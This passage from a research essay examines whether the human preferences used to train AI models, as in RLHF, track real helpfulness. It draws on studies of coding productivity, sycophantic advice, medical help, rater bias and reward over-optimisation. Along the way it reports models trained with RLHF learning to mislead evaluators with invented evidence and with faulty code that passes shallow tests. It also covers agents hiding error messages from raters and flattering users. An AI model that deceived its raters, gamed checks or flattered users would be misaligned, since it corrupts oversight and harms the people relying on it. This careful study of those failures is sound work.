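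Sixteen people working to strict quality standards on code they knew very well cannot represent all programmers. Results on simpler tasks have been very different. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports an earlier controlled trial of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, in which programmers had to write a web server as quickly as possible. According to Becker and colleagues, they were 56% faster with the tool. The task was self-contained, had automatic tests and probably resembled a lot of code in the model's training data.

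The 19% slowdown was also measured with tools that developers have since replaced. In a February update, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had also taken part in the first trial. Their tasks now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits' tasks took an estimated 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

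METR thinks AI probably sped these developers up, and by more than the estimates suggest, because many of them no longer wanted to work without it. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made people choosier too.

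Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on 70 tasks and 50% on another 30 of the same length. The true average saving is 22%, but if developers withhold those 30 tasks, the experiment finds 10%. People's preference for working with AI therefore made its benefit harder to measure. That preference is some evidence of a benefit, but it can't show how large the benefit is, since the developers in the first trial also believed AI was saving them time.

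Surveys don't settle the size either. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Both can be true if AI leads people to do more low-value work. For instance, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an afternoon that would not have been worth a week's work without it. METR collected no results to check these estimates against, but it did look closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

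Kwa (2026), a note by a METR researcher, gives a larger estimate for one company. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of the company's researchers, assuming the code is no wordier or worse than before. Others at METR disagree. Programmers who believe AI saves them time are probably right by now, but nobody has reliably measured whether their estimates of the time saved are accurate.

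### Advice about personal conflicts

People who ask for advice about an argument often want to hear that they were right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested what happens when a model tells them so. In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dilemma taken from Reddit, where readers had judged that the poster was in the wrong. Each participant then read a reply that either endorsed their actions or agreed with Reddit's readers. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not.

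In the live chats, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right. They were 10% less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas, where willingness to make amends was 21% to 28% lower. Participants still trusted the sycophantic replies more and were more inclined to use the model again. They also rated the quality of these replies 9% higher, according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which covers two of the three experiments.

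The researchers separated the effects of agreement and friendliness by writing replies in both a warm and a machine-like tone. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. An Arena-style correction for warm language would therefore not account for what changed people's minds in this experiment.

Participants in these experiments did not choose between two replies, but if people consistently rate agreeable replies higher, those replies would probably also win more direct comparisons. Developers would then be training on choices that favour agreeable replies. The researchers found that existing models often give such replies. When they gave 11 models Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

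It is less certain whether the sycophantic replies harmed anyone. Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they would do, not whether they apologised or the relationship recovered. In the live chats, nobody had independently established who was at fault, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also had no group that received no advice, so the difference between the two kinds of reply may have arisen because sycophantic replies made people less willing to make amends or because critical replies made them more willing.

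The imagined dilemmas partly avoid the problem of deciding who was at fault, because outside readers had agreed that the person asking was wrong. Those readers had heard only that person's side, but people usually tell a story in their own favour, which makes the verdict more persuasive. This is reasonable evidence that people can like advice that makes them judge their own conduct less accurately. The later effects on their relationships have not been measured.

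### Medical decisions

A model can also fail to help someone even when it can produce the right answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people medical scenarios from a set of ten. The participants had to identify conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do next. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used other sources.

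| | Relevant condition identified | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models on their own | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using a model did no better than the control group on either task. Gaps in the models' medical knowledge explain little of the failure to identify conditions, because the models did about 60 percentage points better than their users. In choosing a course of action, the models did only about 12 points better, and someone who followed their advice perfectly would still have made the wrong choice more than 40% of the time.

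Bean and colleagues attribute the failures to the interaction between people and models. A user has to decide which symptoms to mention and which of the model's suggestions to take seriously, and a mistake in either decision can keep the user from getting or using a good answer. The researchers also found that neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how well real users would do.

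This comparison shows a weakness in judging an answer by its text, even when the judge is an expert. A doctor who read one of these models' diagnoses might rightly approve of it, but that wouldn't show whether a patient could have got the same diagnosis from the model or acted on it. The comparison didn't measure preferences, so it can't show that people favour bad medical answers. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but developers would still need to test them with people.

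### Help with emails

For writing, the available study addresses the narrower question of whether people know why they want help. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 office workers pairs of situations that each required writing an email. The situations varied in urgency, effort, the importance of the sender and whether the request was routine. For each pair, the participants picked the email they would rather have AI draft, making 750 choices in all. They then ranked the four factors by how much each had mattered.

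On average, participants ranked urgency first, although it had almost no relation to their choices. They had mostly picked the emails that would take more effort to write. The researchers call this a "complete preference inversion", which overstates it, because the average ranks were almost level, at 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort. Predictions based on people's stated priorities matched their choices 57.7% of the time. Giving all four factors equal weight did slightly better, at 58.9%, and weights based on the choices themselves reached 61.3%.

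The participants never received a draft, so their choices don't show whether AI wrote them a better email or saved them time. These office workers' explanations predicted their choices less well than weighting all four factors equally did. So a developer who suspects that raters are choosing for poor reasons may not find out by asking them to explain their choices.

### Where judgements matched results

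Some signals did match users' actual results. Mozannar and colleagues note that programmers often accept a suggestion to see it properly laid out, then delete it, so the researchers also checked whether accepted code was still there, unchanged, 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. On this measure, GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama both beat the smaller CodeLlama, as they did on time saved. Waiting a minute was enough to correct the order of the two CodeLlama models. With only three models this could be luck, but it makes sense, because by then a programmer has had time to read the code in place and perhaps run it.

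The early experiments with simulated robots are a more convincing case, because training on people's choices worked nearly as well as training on the real score. The choices between maths plans that Balepur and colleagues collected also partly predicted speed, but not accuracy.

In each of these cases, people could see much of what mattered when they made their judgement. The robot was moving in front of them, the code was in their own program, and a plan's length gives a fair idea of how long it will take. But the students choosing mnemonics had to predict what they would remember, and people with a personal conflict had to judge advice before they knew how the other person would react.

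The developers in METR's first trial saw every finished task but still misjudged whether AI had helped or hindered them, because they couldn't see how the work would have gone without it. A programmer who runs two models' versions of the same function, by contrast, can see both results. This suggests that preferences are most trustworthy when people can try both answers before choosing and the result appears quickly, as with a spreadsheet formula or a short piece of code with tests.

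The explanation fits the studies, but none of them tested it, because none varied how much people could see before they judged. The studies also differ in their tasks and in the age of the models. Researchers may be more eager to publish cases where people misjudge what helps them, which would make agreement between what people prefer and what helps them look rarer than it is.

The last column of the table shows how directly each study bears on RLHF. Comparisons of two answers are the most direct.

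| Task | Signal | Outcome | Agreement | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning vocabulary | Choice between mnemonics; rating on reading | Attempts needed to learn the word | None detected | Two answers |
| Short coding tasks | Suggestions accepted; code copied; rating after use | Time per task | Partial: best model first, other two reversed | Models, in separate groups |
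| Short coding tasks | Accepted code still in place up to a minute later | Time per task | Good, but only three models | Models, in separate groups |
| Open-source programming, early 2025 | Time people believed AI had saved | Time taken | Opposite directions | Belief with result |
| Open-source programming, late 2025 | Reluctance to work without AI | Time taken | Probably the same direction; size unknown | Belief with result |
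| Personal conflicts | Ratings of quality and trust | Stated willingness to make amends | Opposite directions, if amends were due | Two styles of answer, in separate groups |
| Medical decisions | Accuracy of the model on its own; no preference recorded | Accuracy of people using it | Poor | Quality of answer with result |
| Drafting emails | Stated reasons for wanting help | Choices between situations; no result measured | Weak | Belief with choice |

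## Why people choose answers that help them less

People can pick the less helpful of two answers without being careless. Some flaws stay hidden until someone uses the answer. Raters may also lack the time or knowledge to check what they read, enjoy being told they are right, or not know what a request was for. These causes affect raters' choices before a developer trains a model on them, and they call for different remedies. For example, giving raters twice as long might help them catch a false date, but it wouldn't show them that instructions for repairing a tap fail at step four.

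### Flaws that appear only in use

Readers of the two tap guides can't see what will happen at step four, so even a serious difference there doesn't affect their choice. If the guides are otherwise equally good, something trivial will decide the vote, such as a friendlier opening sentence.

The coding experiment by Mozannar and colleagues suggested that even a minute of use can change which model's suggestions look better. Psychological research cited in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) similarly suggests that what people say they prefer about an experience can depend on when they are asked.

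A study cited in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) gives more striking figures but weaker evidence that people prefer faulty answers. In the study, 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions contained errors, and people still preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time. But 48% of ChatGPT's answers had no errors, so the ones people preferred could all have been error-free.

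To find out whether people choose less helpful answers because they haven't used them yet, a developer can ask them to choose again after trying both. Suppose 100 people each choose between a short answer and a long one, and 30 later change their minds. If 15 switch in each direction, the first choices were probably noisy. If 25 switch from short to long and only 5 switch the other way, the short answers probably have a flaw that people can't see by reading. This method works for a spreadsheet formula, which takes a minute to test. Nobody can fairly try two guides to fixing the same tap, so there the developer can compare ratings given after reading with ratings given after use, and see which answers' ratings fall the most.

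### Confident answers and hurried raters

Other errors can be detected from the answer alone, but finding them takes work. A rater who has hundreds of answers to get through, or who knows little about the subject, will look for something easier to judge. A confident tone is an obvious candidate, since people who know a subject often sound confident.

Hosking and colleagues first tested which errors affect people's overall opinion of a text. They used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by AI models. One group of online workers marked each text for ten kinds of error, and another group rated its quality from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the rating most, much more than getting facts wrong or misreporting information from the request.

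The researchers then varied the tone. One hidden instruction told the models to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told them to sound cautious and unsure. Workers again marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 answers themselves for each kind of error. The workers missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive answers. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

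This could reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose a cautious model makes a factual error in 30% of its answers and a confident model in 40%. If raters catch 60% of the cautious model's errors but only 40% of the confident model's, they will notice errors in 18% of the cautious answers and 16% of the confident ones. The confident model will then look slightly more accurate, even though it makes more errors.

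Hosking and colleagues also found that answers that sounded more assertive got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Those ratings were partly deserved, because telling models to sound unsure raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. When asked for a sloe gin recipe, one model wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin, which raters were right to mark down. The result about missed errors is more convincing because the researchers excluded refusals from it, although they concede that their own marks were not strictly unbiased.

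First impressions may also affect people's ratings. When workers in one study were shown an answer to a different request, they marked it as less factual, even though the mismatch didn't make its claims any less true.

A developer can test whether raters rely on tone by writing a confident and a cautious version of the same answer, with identical facts, and having a separate group of raters look for errors in each. If raters find fewer errors in the confident version, they are relying on tone.

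### The pleasure of agreement

People like to hear that they are right. An answer that agrees with them may also seem more plausible, because they already believe its conclusion.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and used the results to predict which answer the worker had chosen. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of being chosen. But the workers also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

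The researchers also collected 266 misconceptions and prepared three replies to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the mistake. They scored the replies with a reward model that had been trained partly on human choices and used to train Anthropic's Claude 2. The agreeable reply scored higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. The explained correction usually scored higher than the agreeable reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable reply scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also generally preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

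This second experiment is weak evidence about whether people choose answers because they enjoy being agreed with. The human raters weren't the people who held the misconceptions, so the agreeable replies didn't flatter them. They also couldn't look anything up, and Sharma and colleagues had selected each agreeable reply as the best of 4,096 attempts. The raters' mistakes mainly show that people without expertise struggle to recognise a well-written falsehood when they can't check it.

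More recent evidence suggests that people's general preference for agreement is modest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to score how far answers agreed with users' claims. On Arena, the winning answer agreed with the user more than the losing one did in 28% of battles and less in 20%, a gap of about nine percentage points. In the rest, the two agreed equally. The gap was about 11 points in Anthropic's data and less than two in Community Alignment, a set of comparisons from people in five countries.

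Agreeing with users is often the right thing to do, so the researchers also sorted the claims by whether they were valid. The table gives the same gap, in percentage points, for three kinds of claim:

| Claim made by the user | Arena | Anthropic | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
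| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

If raters cared only about accuracy, the gap would be positive in the first row and negative in the last. On Arena, users favored agreement most when they were wrong about morals or relationships, which fits what Cheng and colleagues found when people asked for advice about conflicts. The researchers report a gap only where they had more than 100 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error would be about 13 points, so the gap of 23.4 is unlikely to be pure chance, but the true gap could be half as large.

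A developer can run the same check on its own data by separating requests where the user is right from those where the user is wrong, then counting how often the more agreeable answer wins in each group. An overall count isn't enough because it mixes raters' enjoyment of flattery with their reasonable approval of answers that confirm something true.

### Requests without a purpose

Suppose a customer asks a model to simplify a paragraph. The best answer probably drops the technical terms if the paragraph is for a school newsletter, but keeps them and shortens the sentences if it is for engineers who are still learning English. A hired rater who doesn't know the audience has to guess. If most raters imagine a newsletter when the paragraph is for engineers, they will agree with each other and still choose the wrong answer. OpenAI's labelers often had to make this kind of guess about customers'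 requests.

Tan and colleagues argue that people making choices like these judge how good something is of its kind, such as how well a reply follows instructions, rather than how good it is for the user overall. They expect reward models trained on such judgements to be a reasonable guide in similar situations but a poor one elsewhere.

There is less direct evidence for this cause than for the others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the three datasets differ partly because raters had different roles. An Arena voter may pick the answer they like, while a participant in a study of values may consider what would be right for others. But the datasets also contain different requests, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of what raters knew or their role.

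One easy test is to have raters write down, before they choose, who they think wants the answer and why. If raters who think it's for a newsletter mostly choose one answer and those who think it's for engineers mostly choose the other, the result depends on information the raters didn't have. The developer can then tell raters the purpose or leave that request out of the data.

### Raters who see only part of the work

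Raters may also not know what the model did. AI agents run programs, search the web and edit files, and the person judging them often sees only a summary. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a sensible rater with incomplete information, who forms a belief about what probably happened, considers how good that would be, and chooses accordingly, with some random error. Apart from that random error, the rater's mistakes come from what they can't see, not from laziness or a fondness for flattery.

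In an example from "When Your AIs Deceive You", an AI agent has to install two pieces of software, and the rater sees only a log of its work. The second installation may fail, and the agent can suppress the error message. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the rater can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

With invented values, suppose the possible outcomes are worth this much to the user:

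| What happened with the second program | Value to the user |
|---|---|
| The agent didn't try to install it | 4 |
| It failed, and the log shows the error | 2 |
| It failed, and the agent hid the error | 0 |

A failed attempt is worse than none because it leaves the computer in a mess, and a hidden failure is worst because the user doesn't know about the mess. Now a rater compares two logs, both from failed attempts. Log A shows the error, so the rater values it at 2. Log B says nothing. If the rater thinks there is a 25% chance that the agent hid a failure, the expected value of log B is

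$$0.25 \times 0 + 0.75 \times 4 = 3$$

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 1 gives log B a 73% chance of winning. If the rater had seen everything, log B would have been worth 0 and won only 12% of the time. The honest log has at least an even chance only if the rater thinks a silent log is at least 50% likely to conceal a failure.

Written answers can have the same problem. One that skips a difficulty may look cleaner than one that admits it.

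Making raters more suspicious can cause a different problem. In the second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so a suspicious rater may assume that the agent skipped it. The agent can prove that it did the work with a long, detailed log, which the user would rather not read. Raters who are suspicious enough will choose the long log, even though the short one would have been better for the user.

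Lang and colleagues call the first fault "deceptive inflation" and the second "overjustification". They prove that at least one of these faults must occur if what raters see is fully determined by what happened and the behaviour they would score highest is not truly the best. Compared with the best behaviour, the one raters favour must then either make them overestimate the results more, or give up something of real value so that they underestimate the results less.

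A developer who knew what raters believed about the things they couldn't see could sometimes correct for this. In a small simulation with artificial raters, this correction led to the best behaviour in three of four cases, while the ordinary method never did. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck. With real people, the developer would have to find out those beliefs first. Testing whether the problem exists is easier. The developer can give some raters the full record and others only the summary. If those with the full record are more likely to choose the answer that reports its errors, the summaries are leaving out something important.

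### One score for people with different needs

Even if everyone chose what helped them, pooling their choices could still lead a developer to the wrong answer. Suppose people ask how to set up a home internet router. Answer A explains every step, and answer B is a short list of settings. Beginners can't follow B, while more experienced people tend to skim A and miss something. The chance that a person chooses B is

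$$P(B \text{ beats } A) = \sigma\big(k(u_B - u_A)\big)$$

Here u is the chance that the answer works for that person, and k measures how reliably people choose the answer that is better for them. With k at 10 and invented success rates, the three groups would choose as follows:

| Group | Share of users | Succeed with A | Succeed with B | Choose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 30% | 90% | 10% | 0% |
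| Regular users | 40% | 80% | 90% | 73% |
| Experts | 30% | 70% | 90% | 88% |
| Everyone | 100% | 80% | 66% | 56% |

In each group, most people choose the answer that works better for them. B wins the vote with 56%, although 80% of users would succeed with A and only 66% with B. Each vote counts the same, but getting the less suitable answer lowers the success rate by 80 percentage points for beginners, 10 for regular users and 20 for experts.

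Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this kind of loss. They divide the highest average benefit a developer could have achieved by the average benefit its method achieves. In the router example, the ratio is 80/66, or about 1.21. A method's distortion is the largest ratio that any population of users could produce.

The loss can be smaller when people choose less reliably. If k is 1 instead of 10, beginners choose A only 69% of the time and experts choose B only 55% of the time. B's total share falls to 47%, so A wins. When people choose less reliably, an answer's share of the votes partly reflects how strongly they prefer it, whereas when they choose very reliably, a slight preference produces nearly the same votes as a strong one.

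Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

$$\frac{k}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

This limit is about 1.08 when k is 1 and about 5 when k is 10, no matter how many people vote. RLHF has a worse guarantee, because its distortion can grow exponentially with k when training penalizes moving away from the starting model and the answers people compared differ greatly from those the starting model usually gives. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote, achieves the best possible guarantee. But it would still choose B in the router example, because B beats A.

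These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues don't measure how often real users come close to them. Their argument also applies to Arena, which combines votes from people with very different tasks into one score for each model. They show that the top-ranked model could serve the average user worse than a lower-ranked one. They also worry that the ranking depends on which models Arena pairs most often, though Arena gives less weight to votes on frequently paired models, which may reduce this problem.

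A developer who can tell which group a user belongs to can do much better. If beginners get answer A and everyone else gets B, 90% of users succeed, more than with either answer alone. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method that does this when groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated choice per person for training. For the worst-served group, the distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Coffee is an easy case because a person's rating of a coffee they have tasted is almost the same as its benefit to them.

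A developer can detect a pooling problem by calculating the winner separately for each group it can identify, such as beginners and experts. If the winner differs between groups, a single score will serve some of them badly. Asking people how much better their chosen answer is would also help, since the beginners and experts in this example would reply very differently.

### Are users the best judges of what helps them?

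The most serious objection to this argument is that researchers have no business telling users what helps them. Only users know how much time they have, what they have already tried and how much tedium they will tolerate, and researchers' measurements leave most of this out. Planorama's users may have preferred shorter plans because they valued their time, and the programmers in METR's first trial may have accepted slower work because it was less tiring. AI developers also have their own interests. A company that overrules its users can always say it is acting for their good, and it can make the same mistake for millions of people at once.

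Tan and colleagues accept part of this. They think a score fitted to people's preferences can be adequate for a narrow task, such as planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people usually know how to weigh correctness against length. But they object to treating preferences as fundamental, because people form preferences from their reasons and values, change them as they learn, and adapt them to what is available. Someone who has only had poor advice, for instance, may be content with it.

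One response would be to give people what they would want if they were better informed. Tan and colleagues think this only partly solves the problem, since people also change their values for reasons other than better information. For general-purpose assistants, they propose that everyone with a stake negotiate and agree on a standard for what a good assistant should do. But people would then argue about who takes part, and a committee's idea of a good assistant could be just as paternalistic as a company's.

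A more modest reply is that a person's goal differs from their guess about which answer will achieve it. Someone who chooses Guide A to fix a dripping tap is guessing that it will work, and the guess can be wrong even though the goal is their own. Telling them that Guide B has worked for more people isn't paternalistic. If they then switch, their first choice was a mistaken guess, but if they stay with Guide A because they enjoy tinkering, the developer has misunderstood their goal and should let them have Guide A.

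This reply works less well when the goal is unclear. Someone who describes a quarrel with their sister may want to repair the relationship, or may only want to feel better that evening. Cheng and colleagues treated willingness to make amends as the better outcome, and a person who wanted comfort could fairly object to that. Someone who wants comfort may vote for the agreeable answer, but so may someone who wants to repair the relationship and dislikes criticism. The developer can't tell which goal a person has from the vote, but can often find out by asking.

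## What happens when models are trained or selected to win approval

Developers train models on thousands of people's choices between answers, then release the versions that win most often. A rater who occasionally picks the less helpful answer does little harm, but training and selection can turn a modest error in people's choices into one that shapes every answer a model gives. How much users lose depends on how closely people's preferences match what helps them and how strongly the developer optimizes for those preferences.

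### Picking the best of 16

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a request, and the developer keeps the one that people would like best. Suppose too that preference and help are jointly normal across possible answers (each follows a bell curve), with a correlation of ρ. On average, the best-liked of the 16 is about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean for preference. For help, the expected gain is

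$$\text{gain in help} = \rho \times 1.77$$

which is 0.18 standard deviations when ρ is 0.1 and 0.88 when it is 0.5. A developer who could choose by help directly would gain the full 1.77. Generating more answers widens the gap:

| Answers to choose from | Gain in preference | Gain in help if ρ = 0.1 | Gain in help if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.18 | 0.88 |
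| 100 | 2.51 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.32 | 1.62 |

In this model, the better-liked of two random answers is also more helpful with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 53% when ρ is 0.1 and 67% when ρ is 0.5. After a rough correction for wrong labels, the Planorama users picked the better plan about 57% of the time, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.22. Choosing the answer they liked best out of 16 would then raise helpfulness by about 0.39 standard deviations, though the true gain could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.85.

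Help never falls in this calculation as long as ρ is positive. It falls only if the features that win votes also make the answer worse for the user. A friendly opening sentence wastes a few seconds, while false reassurance about a symptom can do serious harm. The harm can also grow as the developer trains or selects harder for approval. One extra paragraph in a repair guide may supply a missing step, but ten may make that step hard to find. Few ordinary answers have ten extra paragraphs, so a correlation measured on ordinary answers would not reveal this problem.

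### Early evidence of over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, traced how this happens as training continues. Asking people to judge answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose, levelled off and eventually fell. When the researchers picked the best of many answers, the large model's score followed the curve

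$$\text{score} = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

Here d measures how far the answers have moved from what the starting model would usually write, and a and b depend on the smaller reward model. The score peaks when d is a/2b and returns to its starting value when d is a/b. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d. Larger reward models and more data delayed the fall. A penalty for moving away from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping early.

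The large reward model was a substitute for people's preferences, so the fall came from errors in copying its choices. Any errors people make in choosing would add to these.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained models on three sets of preference data and found that most of the rise in reward came from longer answers. When they used a reward based only on length, it reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary RLHF had made over the starting model, as judged by an AI system simulating people's choices. The improvement may have been partly real, but the developer could have achieved most of it without collecting any human ratings.

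Both studies used models as judges, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used people and compared their approval with the correct answers. The evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long passage, or a program written to solve a set problem. They approved more of the models' work after the models were trained with RLHF, although no more of it was correct. The share of wrong work they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 points for the programs.

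The models had learned to support wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tried. People with an hour for each answer would have caught more of these problems, but raters who produce training data seldom have that long. This experiment is one of the few that measured both approval and correctness for the same answers.

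### When training makes a model more sycophantic

Agreeing with users can win their votes even when it harms them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes a model agree more often with users who are wrong. They start from the standard solution for RLHF, which weights an answer with reward r by e^(r/β), so a smaller β means training favors high-reward answers more strongly. They then divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user's mistake and those that correct it. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(r/β) is higher among the answers that agree than among those that correct.

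With gentle training, this amounts to comparing the average rewards of the two groups. With harder training, a few very high-scoring answers can decide the outcome. Take an invented case where the starting model agrees with the mistake half the time. Every correction has a reward of 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of 0, but one in ten is so persuasive that it scores 3. On average the reward model favours correction, by 1 to 0.3, yet training leads to this:

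| Training | How often the model agrees with the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| β = 2 | 45% |
| β = 1 | 52% |
| β = 0.5 | 85% |

A developer who tested a lightly trained version would see less sycophancy and might expect the full run to reduce it further. Training has little effect on sycophancy if the starting model almost always corrects the user's mistake, because there are few agreeing answers to reinforce, though a very high reward for those answers could still make them more common.

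The reward model learns from raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues show that, under the Bradley-Terry formula, whether it favours agreement depends on the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one. This can differ from agreement's share of the votes. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time against nine in ten corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is much better. Agreement then wins 54% of the votes, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward model slightly favours correction. When votes are this close, a developer who only counts how often agreement wins can misjudge which kind of answer the reward model favours.

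To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions and added a mistaken suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then generated many answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As they generated more answers, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

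So the reward models favoured correction more often than not, and optimisation made many answers more truthful. The researchers had instructed the model to agree or to correct, so its answers may differ from those a model writes without such instructions. They also tested only reward models, so the figures don't measure how often raters themselves favour agreement.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example above with β at 0.5, subtracting 0.86 would keep agreement at 50%. They prove that this kind of penalty changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing agreement from increasing. They haven't tested it in training, and it requires software that can detect when a user is wrong and when an answer agrees. A model trained this way may learn to exploit the software's mistakes.

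They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the request judges the answers, because that person may share the misconception. If so, Arena's voters are more prone to the bias because they judge answers to their own prompts, though they also know better what they meant. No one seems to have tested this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the same reasoning to biases that change with the rater's state.

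### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT users who press the thumbs-up button are judging answers to their own requests. In April 2025, OpenAI gave those judgements a larger role in training GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, and had to withdraw the updated model within days.

OpenAI finished releasing the update to ChatGPT, which some 500 million people were using each week, on Friday 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company responded by changing the model's standing instructions on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

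OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". On 2 May it gave a more specific account. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user, and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

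Before the release, the update had generally done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its change of tone, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

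The user trial was very unlikely to expose the problem. In these trials, OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. It had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings, so it was checking the result with much the same signal, and a flattering model would pass. The expert testers' evidence was more independent but vague, and a company that delayed every update because someone felt uneasy would also delay many good ones.

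The diagnosis is uncertain. OpenAI described it as an early assessment, published no figures, and did not mention in either account retraining the model without the thumbs ratings to see whether the flattery disappeared. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy, to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Satisfaction over months should reflect more of an answer's consequences than a click does, but it is still the user's judgement rather than a measurement of help.

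### What Meta's chatbot did for hearts

Han and colleagues did publish figures for a similar experiment, the one in which they trained Meta's chatbot partly to win hearts from users. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week later. They then randomly assigned users to a version trained without the heart reward or to one of two versions trained with it:

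| | No heart reward | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 messages | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

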